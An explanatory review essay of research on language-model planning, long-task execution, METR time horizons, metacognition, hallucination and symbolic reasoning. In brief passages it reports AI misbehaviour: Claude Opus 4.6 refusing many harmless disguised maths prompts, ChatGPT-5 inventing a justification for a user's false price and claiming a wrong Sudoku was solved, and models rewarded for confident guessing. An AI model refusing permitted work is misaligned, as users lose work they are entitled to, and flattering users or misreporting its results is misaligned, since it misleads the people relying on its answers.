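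In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested language models on planning problems and published the results as *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. Their test set became PlanBench, which researchers still use. It includes Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver moves blocks one at a time to turn one set of stacks into another. PlanBench's versions have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, according to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). Even so, early models could not reliably solve simple planning problems, and some failed every problem when researchers changed the names of the objects and actions but kept the logic. Park cites the 2022 paper as evidence that models have difficulty planning, although he says elsewhere that they have improved significantly.

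Some recent models score highly on PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 per cent of the problems across four sets, two of which disguise a familiar puzzle by renaming its parts. GPT-5.4 did much worse unaided, but with a pipeline built around PDDL it solved every problem in three sets and over 90 per cent in the fourth. Both models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much they do, so different settings might account for part of the gap between them.

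Corrêa and colleagues built a much harder test. They generated 45 new examples of each of eight types of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps. The models could write out their reasoning but had no tools, so they could not run a planner. The researchers also made a second version of every problem, replacing all the names with random strings, so that "stack red on blue" might become "xq7 m2 k9".

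| System | Standard problems solved (of 360) | Renamed problems solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a planner) | 234 | 234 |

Renaming does not affect Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 improved so much on its predecessors because OpenAI probably trained it specifically on problems that require reasoning.

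Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems after renaming, but its written reasoning shows that it often recognised the disguised puzzle. For example, it identified a grid on which the solver pushes boxes as Sokoban, a well-known computer game. It may therefore have drawn on similar puzzles from its training. However, it recognised only four of the eight types, and it solved seven fewer problems among those four and seven fewer among the other four, so recognition does not seem to explain its success.

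The scores do not show how far ahead the models planned. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This always works and takes little foresight. The test accepted any valid plan, however inefficient. Gemini was weaker at Sokoban, in which one bad push can trap a box permanently. It solved 15 of the 45 standard problems, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. The planners also used far less computing power and typically finished within seconds.

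Despite these limits, some models trained by gradient descent find valid plans about as often as specialised software if they can write out their reasoning. This is good evidence that statistical learning alone is enough for short-term planning. It is not evidence against Park's claim about year-long projects, because each problem and its solution fitted within the model's context.

### Carrying out a long plan

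A correct plan can still fail if the model makes a mistake in carrying it out. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, makes its errors independently and never corrects them. Its chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ. With 99 per cent accuracy per step, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps H that a model can complete with an overall success rate s:

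H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would hardly change its score on a test of single steps, but it would let the model reliably complete tasks about ten times as long.

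In the best-known test of carrying out long sequences of steps, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave several puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, to models that reason in writing (*The Illusion of Thinking*). The solver has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The models had to list every move without using tools, and the main models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

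Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models' accuracy began to drop sharply at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Giving them the algorithm did not help. As the puzzles neared the size the models could not solve, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

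*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the scoring did not distinguish reasoning from writing out hundreds of moves. It describes a preliminary test in which several models wrote a short program to print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although the full solution has 32,767 moves. It also points out that each move in the puzzle is trivial to choose, so a long solution does not make the puzzle hard to plan.

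In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the standard program is probably in the models' training data, so writing it shows little understanding. They also denied that the models had run out of room, because with eight disks the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255. They conceded some points to their critics by dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also dropped the larger versions of a river-crossing puzzle, because these need a bigger boat than they had allowed.

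If errors compounded at a constant rate per move, a model that solved the five-disk puzzle 95 per cent of the time would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 66 per cent of the time. The actual drop was much steeper, so the number of moves alone does not explain it. But the critics are right that the models did not fail mainly because they could not find a plan, since they failed at about the same point when they already had the algorithm. Their errors probably became more frequent as the task went on.

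Sinha and colleagues found this pattern in a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The models could see their earlier totals but had to answer without writing out their working. Almost all of them got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15.

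The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. The largest models were almost perfectly accurate after a long error-free history, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will tend to follow a run of wrong answers with another wrong answer. This fits Park's description of language models as systems that respond automatically to cues.

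The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing. Their accuracy on turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely one. The system also deleted their earlier reasoning after each turn, which may have helped by making them work out each sum afresh. Neither explanation involves a separate memory.

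Models could also do much more in a single turn when they wrote out their working. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers each model could add with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without working, even very large models could not add more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps under the formula, but this is a rough estimate because a model can split a sum into parts and correct its own mistakes. GPT-5 also produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in the planning test by Corrêa and colleagues. The collapse the Apple researchers observed at a few hundred moves was therefore not a fixed limit on models trained by gradient descent.

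### Time horizons

A running total is an artificial task, and software projects are closer to real work. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates such tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, which is a model connected to software tools, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the probability of success for a task of length t:

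P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agents can write out their reasoning, and those that can edit files can also save notes to use later.

In February 2026 METR put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. A correction to the curve-fitting in March lowered the 50 per cent figure to about 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above that length.

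The gap between the two horizons for Opus 4.6 is much wider than compounding errors would produce. If a model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, its 50 per cent horizon would be about three times its 80 per cent horizon. In the February figures it is almost 14 times as long. Tasks of the same length evidently differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR found this with GPT-5, whose 50 per cent horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The curve that gives the two horizons for Opus 4.6 would put its 90 per cent horizon at only about 14 minutes, which matters because a project with many dependent stages needs each stage to be reliable.

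A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and METR warns against reading it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 16-hour task in a few hours. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether it could hold a goal for weeks. They are still more relevant to planning than the running total, because METR excludes tasks that can easily be split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, whereas debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault, can count as a long task.

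METR acknowledges other limits. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the work as a whole. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and an experienced employee would often be faster. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold.

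In November 2026, METR published a further update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that progress remained exponential on some measures but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

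Training methods may explain this weakness. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. A lack of episodic memory is a less likely cause, at least of the poor scoring, because a philosophical argument usually fits easily within a model's context and judging it doesn't require remembering it for weeks.

### From benchmarks to real projects

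A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. If the 50 per cent horizon kept doubling every four months, as it did on METR's earlier chart, it would grow from 16 hours to 2,000 in a little over two years. This extrapolation goes far beyond the range in which METR trusted its measurements and assumes that progress on tidy tasks carries over to ordinary work.

Data from inside AI companies gives some reason to doubt that assumption. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares such forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. He also finds that real work is messier than benchmark tasks and that AI manages much shorter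 stretches of it. Naam is a commentator arguing a case, and a few months is a short period for judging a trend. Still, the agents were doing the kind of work that Park's claim covers, and benchmark results seem to have overstated how well they would do it.

Researchers have used business simulations to test long projects directly. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock and trying to keep it profitable. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a run lasted about 2,000 messages. The models could write out their thinking as they went. Some runs made good profits, but every model, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable one tested, had runs that went badly wrong. In a typical failure, the model wrongly concluded that an order had arrived, then either drifted off task and repeated itself or gave up on the business.

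Park says that current models show little sign of inhibition or task-switching, the abilities that let people drop an unhelpful course of action and return to their goal. The models that got stuck on a tangent in Vending-Bench seem to have lacked these abilities. Park expects them to become important once models have episodic memory and can take on longer projects, but the models in Vending-Bench already needed them.

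Backlund and Petersson argue that a full context did not directly cause the failures, because the models generally stopped making progress well after the context had filled up. This counts against the simplest version of Park's explanation, in which a model starts to fail as soon as its early work drops out of the context. But losing that work could still have a delayed effect, because a model might cope without its early records until it needed one of them, such as an order's delivery date.

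These models are now old, and the current version of the test, Vending-Bench 2, is more demanding. It covers a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the model. This comes close to Park's standard in length, but such simulations are scored mainly on how much money the business makes. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that a final result of that kind reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A model could also earn a steady profit from routine restocking, which mainly requires knowing its current stock and cash. Writing a 1,000-page book is different because a detail on page 12 may limit what can happen on page 900.

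## Tests of knowing what one knows

In Vending-Bench, models wrongly concluded that an order had arrived. A shopkeeper who was unsure would have checked the stockroom. Doing so takes both parts of metacognition: monitoring (noticing the doubt) and control (acting on it). Someone can monitor well without using the result. For example, a student may know she is guessing and still answer because a blank earns no marks.

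### Scoring confidence

The simplest measure of monitoring is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model states 80 per cent confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. When confidence varies, researchers group the answers by confidence, calculate the gap for each group and average the gaps to get the expected calibration error.

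A model that is right 60 per cent of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 60 per cent confidence in every answer, but nobody could use its confidence to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

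The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.6 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50 per cent confidence every time.

| Confidence stated for 100 answers, 60 of them right | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
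|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all | 20 points | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 60% for all | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 30% for the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

An experimenter can score control by letting the model decline to answer and deducting points for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − 3(1 − p) on average, so answering is better than declining only if p is above 0.75. The model in the first row would answer everything and lose 60 points. The model in the last row would answer only the 50 questions it was 90 per cent sure of and gain 30.

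### Early evidence on self-knowledge

Park relies on two early studies, and the first is more favourable to language models than he suggests. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Their calibration was much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because even the largest model chose it too rarely.

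The models were worse at judging answers they had produced themselves. When the researchers showed a model its own answer and asked whether it was true, the probability it gave stayed close to 50 per cent unless it was also shown examples of the task. With examples, the estimates were reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50 per cent were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

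Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before they answered it. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained an extra output to predict the proportion that were right. After this training on trivia alone, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on a text-completion task. Its confidence on unfamiliar tasks was often badly calibrated, and usually too low. The ability transferred unevenly, but the arithmetic result shows that Park goes too far in concluding that this kind of self-evaluation works only on the kinds of question the model has practised.

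The predictor had learned more than which questions sound difficult. For example, the largest model estimated an 18 per cent chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The estimate rose to 78 per cent when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to its context, although the model had been trained to make such estimates only on questions without articles.

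The predictor might still have been judging mainly how hard a question is for anyone. To check this, the researchers trained two models of equal size on different text and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them could answer. On average, model A gave itself a 46 per cent chance of answering the questions that only it could answer, and a 41 per cent chance on those that only model B could answer. Model B gave itself 48 per cent on its own questions and 41 per cent on A's. Each model therefore had a little knowledge of its own abilities in particular.

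### Learning to correct mistakes

The second study tested self-correction, which requires control as well as monitoring. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside information about whether the first answer was right. The table gives the percentage of right answers on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

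| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | Mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2 | Mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2 | Common sense | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier work had reported that reviewing helped, but in some of those studies a program with access to the right answers stopped the review as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains under that condition. GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7 per cent, because the model could no longer replace a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. The large falls in score are convincing, but the smaller ones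 for GPT-4 are less certain, since the researchers gave it only 200 questions from each set.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes the conclusion. It reports that four models successfully corrected themselves when the request to review an answer did not hint that it was wrong and the model always picked its most probable next token. However, Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 under similar conditions, including a request saying that the answer might be correct or incorrect, and accuracy still fell. Models may do better when they notice a mistake while working. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning, and even models without special training in reasoning could often recover as they continued.

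Park calls the limits that Huang and colleagues found fundamental, but Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that training could shift them. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.6 per cent on the first attempt to 41.4 per cent on the second. Training it to imitate examples of successful corrections did not solve the problem. Depending on the examples, the model either kept changing right answers to wrong ones or learned to leave nearly every answer unchanged.

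Ordinary reinforcement learning also taught the model to keep its first answer. On the training problems, a model can earn as much reward by giving the best possible first answer and repeating it as by learning to correct itself. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. In the first stage, they rewarded good second attempts but kept first attempts close to the original model's, so that there were still mistakes to correct. In the second, they trained both attempts and added a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one, with a matching penalty for turning a right answer into a wrong one.

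| Gemini 1.5 Flash | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers corrected (% of all problems) | Right answers spoiled (% of all problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After training | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The change from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4 is an improvement of 15.6 points, but 14.4 of those came from spoiling fewer right answers, which a model could also do by never changing an answer. The trained model's selectivity is better evidence of monitoring, since it corrected about 14.5 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled only about 2.3 per cent of its right ones. A similar method with Gemini 1.0 Pro produced a gain of 12.2 points between attempts on programming problems separate from those used in training.

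Park writes that a model with true metacognition could recognise and correct its own reasoning errors without external feedback. The trained model did this to a modest extent. It needed an answer checker during training but not during the test, and it had no separate memory. It failed to correct most of its mistakes, so Park may still be right that something is missing, but the earlier results no longer show that gradient training cannot produce the skill.

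### Tests without self-description

Language models are trained on many passages in which people describe their doubts, so a model can write a convincing account of its own uncertainty without using any information about its internal state. Animals can't give such accounts, so researchers often let them skip difficult trials and check whether they skip the ones they would have failed. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this approach for models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

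In Ackerman's Delegate Game, the model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the goal was to maximise the team's score. The model had already seen a record of how well the teammate did on similar questions. Ackerman knew from an earlier test which questions the model could answer, so he could check whether it kept those and passed on the rest. The questions came from a set of difficult science problems and a set of obscure facts.

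A model might do well by passing on questions that look difficult. Ackerman therefore controlled for topic, length and other visible signs of difficulty, including human difficulty ratings for the science questions. Many models still tended to keep the questions they could answer, and newer models generally did so more. But the relationship was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.3 for any model on any question set, which corresponds to about 9 per cent of the variation in its decisions. Few models showed the effect on every set.

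Part of the weakness may come from how monitoring was measured. If a model is sure of a wrong answer, it can pass on only the questions it doubts and still appear to monitor itself poorly. For some models, Ackerman could instead measure how evenly the probabilities were spread across the answer options, which is a more direct sign of doubt. The correlations between this measure and the decisions to delegate reached nearly 0.5. Control was sometimes weaker than monitoring. Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly, and Ackerman suspects that their later training had made them less likely to defer.

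The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and is told, truthfully or not, that its previous answer was wrong, but it does not see that answer. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and choose something else. Because changes in wording alone can alter a model's answers, Ackerman compared the results with a neutral version in which the model was told only that its response had been lost. Some recent models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong than in the neutral version, though the effect was again modest. Some seemed to use strategies other than predicting their own answers, but none of the alternative explanations Ackerman tested could account for the success of the GPT models. Models that did well in one game did not reliably do well in the other, so estimating one's confidence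 and predicting one's answer may be separate skills.

These results fit the view in *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) that AI systems have rudimentary metacognition but fail at more complex forms, such as judging the strength of their evidence. But the newest models Ackerman tested were more than a year old by late 2026, and the trend he found suggests that later ones may do better.

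### Two explanations of hallucination

Hallucination is the most familiar failure of metacognition in language models. Park attributes it to the lack of source records. Without them, he argues, a model cannot tell what it knows from what merely sounds plausible.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a different explanation in two parts. The first concerns the initial training on text. A model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can be used to classify statements as true or false by accepting those with a high enough probability. The researchers prove that the rate at which a model generates false statements must be at least roughly twice its error rate on this classification. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would help with the classification. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once,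 a model with only this initial training should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion for a simpler case.

This does not make hallucination inevitable, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. The second part explains why later training has not taught models to give that answer often enough. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose one model correctly answers 60 of 100 questions and declines the rest, while another correctly answers the same 60 and guesses the other 40, getting four right. The second model scores higher, 64 to 60, despite giving 36 false answers. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare this with students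 who bluff in exams.

The comparison fits poorly with Park's argument, because the students have working hippocampi. Some of the examples fit poorly too. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to answer only if it knew. In ten trials it answered two or three, although the right answer is one. The word was in the question, so the model did not need to remember where it had learned anything. Park's own example, from the computer game StarCraft, has a similar weakness, because the model had the right fact and failed to use it. ChatGPT-5 correctly said that a building costs 200 units of gas, but when the user then asked a question that assumed a price of 150, it invented a reason for the lower figure.

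The explanations differ on what would happen if developers penalised wrong answers but left the model's memory unchanged. On Kalai and colleagues' account, the model would decline more of the questions it was likely to get wrong. If Park is right that a model without source records cannot tell what it knows, the model would decline more questions overall, but it would decline those it could have answered about as readily as those it could not, except on kinds of question it had practised.

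A fall in hallucinations would not distinguish between them, since a model could also hallucinate less by declining questions at random. Suppose a model that would get 60 of 100 questions right declines 30 of them. If it chooses those 30 at random, it loses about 18 right answers and avoids about 12 wrong ones, so its accuracy on the 70 it attempts is still about 60 per cent. If it loses only five right answers and avoids 25 wrong ones, it gets 55 of the 70 right, or 79 per cent. The test should therefore measure accuracy on the attempted questions, and use kinds of question that the new training did not cover.

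The evidence so far favours Kalai and colleagues' view on familiar kinds of question. The models that Kadavath and colleagues trained could tell fairly well which trivia they knew, with no record of sources. They did worse on some new tasks, which is closer to what Park would expect. Neither result shows how much hallucination comes from how models are scored, and Kalai and colleagues base their account of later training on an argument about incentives rather than on measurements.

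The reverse experiment would add a memory and leave the scoring alone. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also applies to models that search for information. When a search finds nothing useful, such a model would still gain by guessing. A record of sources would help a model say where a particular fact came from, which scoring cannot do. However, an amnesic patient who lacks such a record may still be able to judge whether the fact is likely to be right.

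### Is learned self-checking real?

Park can still reply that training has merely instilled such self-assessment. He says a model writes "I will think again" because human raters rewarded such phrases, and he cites a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues on unfaithful explanations in written reasoning. Unfaithful explanations are a good reason to distrust what a model writes about its own thinking, but they do not show that it lacks a usable estimate of its accuracy. Ackerman's games were designed to look for such an estimate without relying on what the model writes.

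How a skill was learned does not settle what the skill is. A girl who checks her sums only because her teacher gives marks for it is still checking them if she finds her mistakes, but not if she writes "checked" under every sum without looking. Similarly, a model's "I don't know" reflects monitoring if it depends on whether the model is likely to be right, and imitation if it depends only on how such questions usually sound. Ackerman's results suggest that models do some of both, since they often relied on visible signs of difficulty even when they seemed to have a better signal. Experiments can test for monitoring more directly by altering a model's internal activity and checking whether the model detects the change.

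Park also describes these abilities as the model estimating the accuracy of its text and then using the estimate as context. He intends this as a contrast with metacognition, but estimating one's accuracy is metacognitive monitoring, and using the estimate is metacognitive control. He might answer that people observe their own knowledge directly, while models only infer theirs. Johnson and colleagues point out that cognitive scientists disagree about how much access people have to their own thinking. On one view, people infer their reasons afterwards from what they did, much as an observer would. If that view is right and inference disqualifies models, it also disqualifies people.

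If Park means conscious awareness, none of these tests could detect it in a model or an animal. He cites research on monkeys as evidence that explicit memory supports metacognition, and that research has to rely on behaviour because monkeys cannot describe their thoughts. If he accepts behavioural evidence from monkeys but rejects it from models, he needs a reason to think that the same behaviour has different causes in the two.

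His most promising reason is that a model's self-assessment may fail in unfamiliar situations, which would suggest that it relies on a collection of learned cues. The poor transfer from trivia to mathematical word problems supports this. But when Kadavath and colleagues trained the same predictor on three more kinds of task, its AUROC on the word problems rose from 0.62 to 0.75, even though it still had not been trained on them.

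## Tests of symbolic reasoning

Someone who has grasped a rule can apply it to new cases. Park thinks language models rely instead on learned cues, so they may fail as soon as those cues change, and illustrates this with five exchanges with ChatGPT-5.

| Task | What ChatGPT-5 did | Park's interpretation | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say where the sun rises | Answered "east", then "west" after the conversation introduced a hypothesis that the Earth's rotation had reversed | Context can override even basic facts | The second answer follows the hypothesis |
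| Explain the price of a StarCraft building | Gave the right price, then justified a false one that the user had assumed | The model does not check claims against what it knows | Training has taught it to go along with users |
| Add 108 ones | Answered 120, but was right with half as many | The model does not apply the rule of addition | It lost count in a long row of identical items |
| Swap "a" and "e" in everything it writes | Wrote "cen" for "can" but made mistakes elsewhere | The model cannot adopt a new rule at once | It handles tokens, which often contain several letters |
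| Solve a Sudoku | Produced a wrong grid and claimed success | The model does not apply logical rules | It slipped in a long chain of deductions and did not check the result |

The sunrise exchange is the weakest evidence, because the sun really would rise in the west if the Earth turned the other way. The row of ones is more interesting. Park argues that a model lacks explicit processing if it solves one problem but fails a closely related one that requires exactly the same knowledge. By that standard, an accountant who adds a short column correctly and a long one wrongly would lack explicit processing too. A model that lacks the rule should also make errors on short sums, whereas a model that loses its place should do worse as the row gets longer. ChatGPT-5 succeeded with half as many ones, which fits the second explanation better.

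The model's failure on the Sudoku does not fit easily with Park's wider account. He expects reinforcement learning to excel at tasks like this one, which has a finite set of moves and a solution that a program can check instantly. The failure may show only that OpenAI had not trained the model much on Sudoku.

Each exchange is a single illustrative case, and nobody seems to have published repeat tests on newer models. Even if a newer model succeeded, Park would attribute the success to extra training examples.

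### Changing a problem but keeping its rule

Perturbation tests change a problem's wording, names, numbers or structure but keep the rule needed to solve it. If a model becomes less accurate, it may have been relying on something other than the rule.

The best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 school mathematics questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did better on the original questions than on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the stronger models.

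Irrelevant remarks caused much larger drops in accuracy. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted five and answered 185. Every model's accuracy fell, by over 65 per cent for the small model Phi-3-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

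Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The 5,000 new questions are 50 versions each of only 100 problems, so they are not 5,000 independent tests. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which made the arithmetic harder. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, one of which only reworded the worked examples.

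Another of the eight, phi-2, still did worse on the new versions when it answered in words, but not when it wrote a program to do the calculation, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. A model that sets up the right calculation with unfamiliar numbers has applied the rule, even if it then adds them wrongly. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the questions with irrelevant remarks, so their criticism does not apply to the kiwi result.

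Later models seem less fragile. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that, of the models tested, only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the text contained distracting material. The stronger models largely coped with changes in format and wording. But a good score on this material is now hard to interpret. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) points out that the GSM-Symbolic questions were public before Claude Haiku 4.5's training cutoff, so the model may have seen them.

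### Disguised competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers disguised each problem in 13 ways that left the mathematics intact, and gave the models any instructions they needed to undo the disguise. Some disguises come close to testing symbolic reasoning as defined here. For example, the researchers replaced the variable p with the arbitrary label "3(p)", or told the models that "most" would mean "least". All eight models handled such substitutions relatively well.

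The models differed much more when the researchers reversed the text or wrote it in a grid. Across all 13 disguises, accuracy fell by an average of 3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for some models with publicly available weights. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52 per cent, mainly because it refused many of the prompts. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack.

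One result supports Park. Gemini solved 99 per cent of one year's problems when the text wound back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65 per cent when it wound up and down the columns. The decoding rule is the same except for its direction, so someone who had grasped it should manage both, though perhaps more slowly. However, Gemini struggled to recover the text, and could clearly solve the mathematics once it had.

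Golikov and colleagues also asked models to solve several unrelated problems in a row, and scored only the last. The models with public weights did worse after solving other problems, partly because they kept attending to the earlier working. The proposed remedy is to let a model clear that working from its context, so the problem was too much accessible memory. Park's design includes forgetting, but its purpose is to weaken old associations to make room for new ones, not to help a model ignore a finished calculation.

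### Extending a rule

Recognising a rule in disguise is easier than taking it somewhere new. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, used 40 problem templates to test three kinds of extension:

- **Exploratory:** using a known method on a more complex case, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practising on eight-sided ones.
- **Compositional:** combining two methods learned separately, such as finding common factors of whole numbers and factorising polynomials, to find the common factor of two polynomials.
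- **Transformative:** giving up a familiar method that has become too cumbersome, such as counting arrangements case by case, and counting everything before subtracting the invalid ones.

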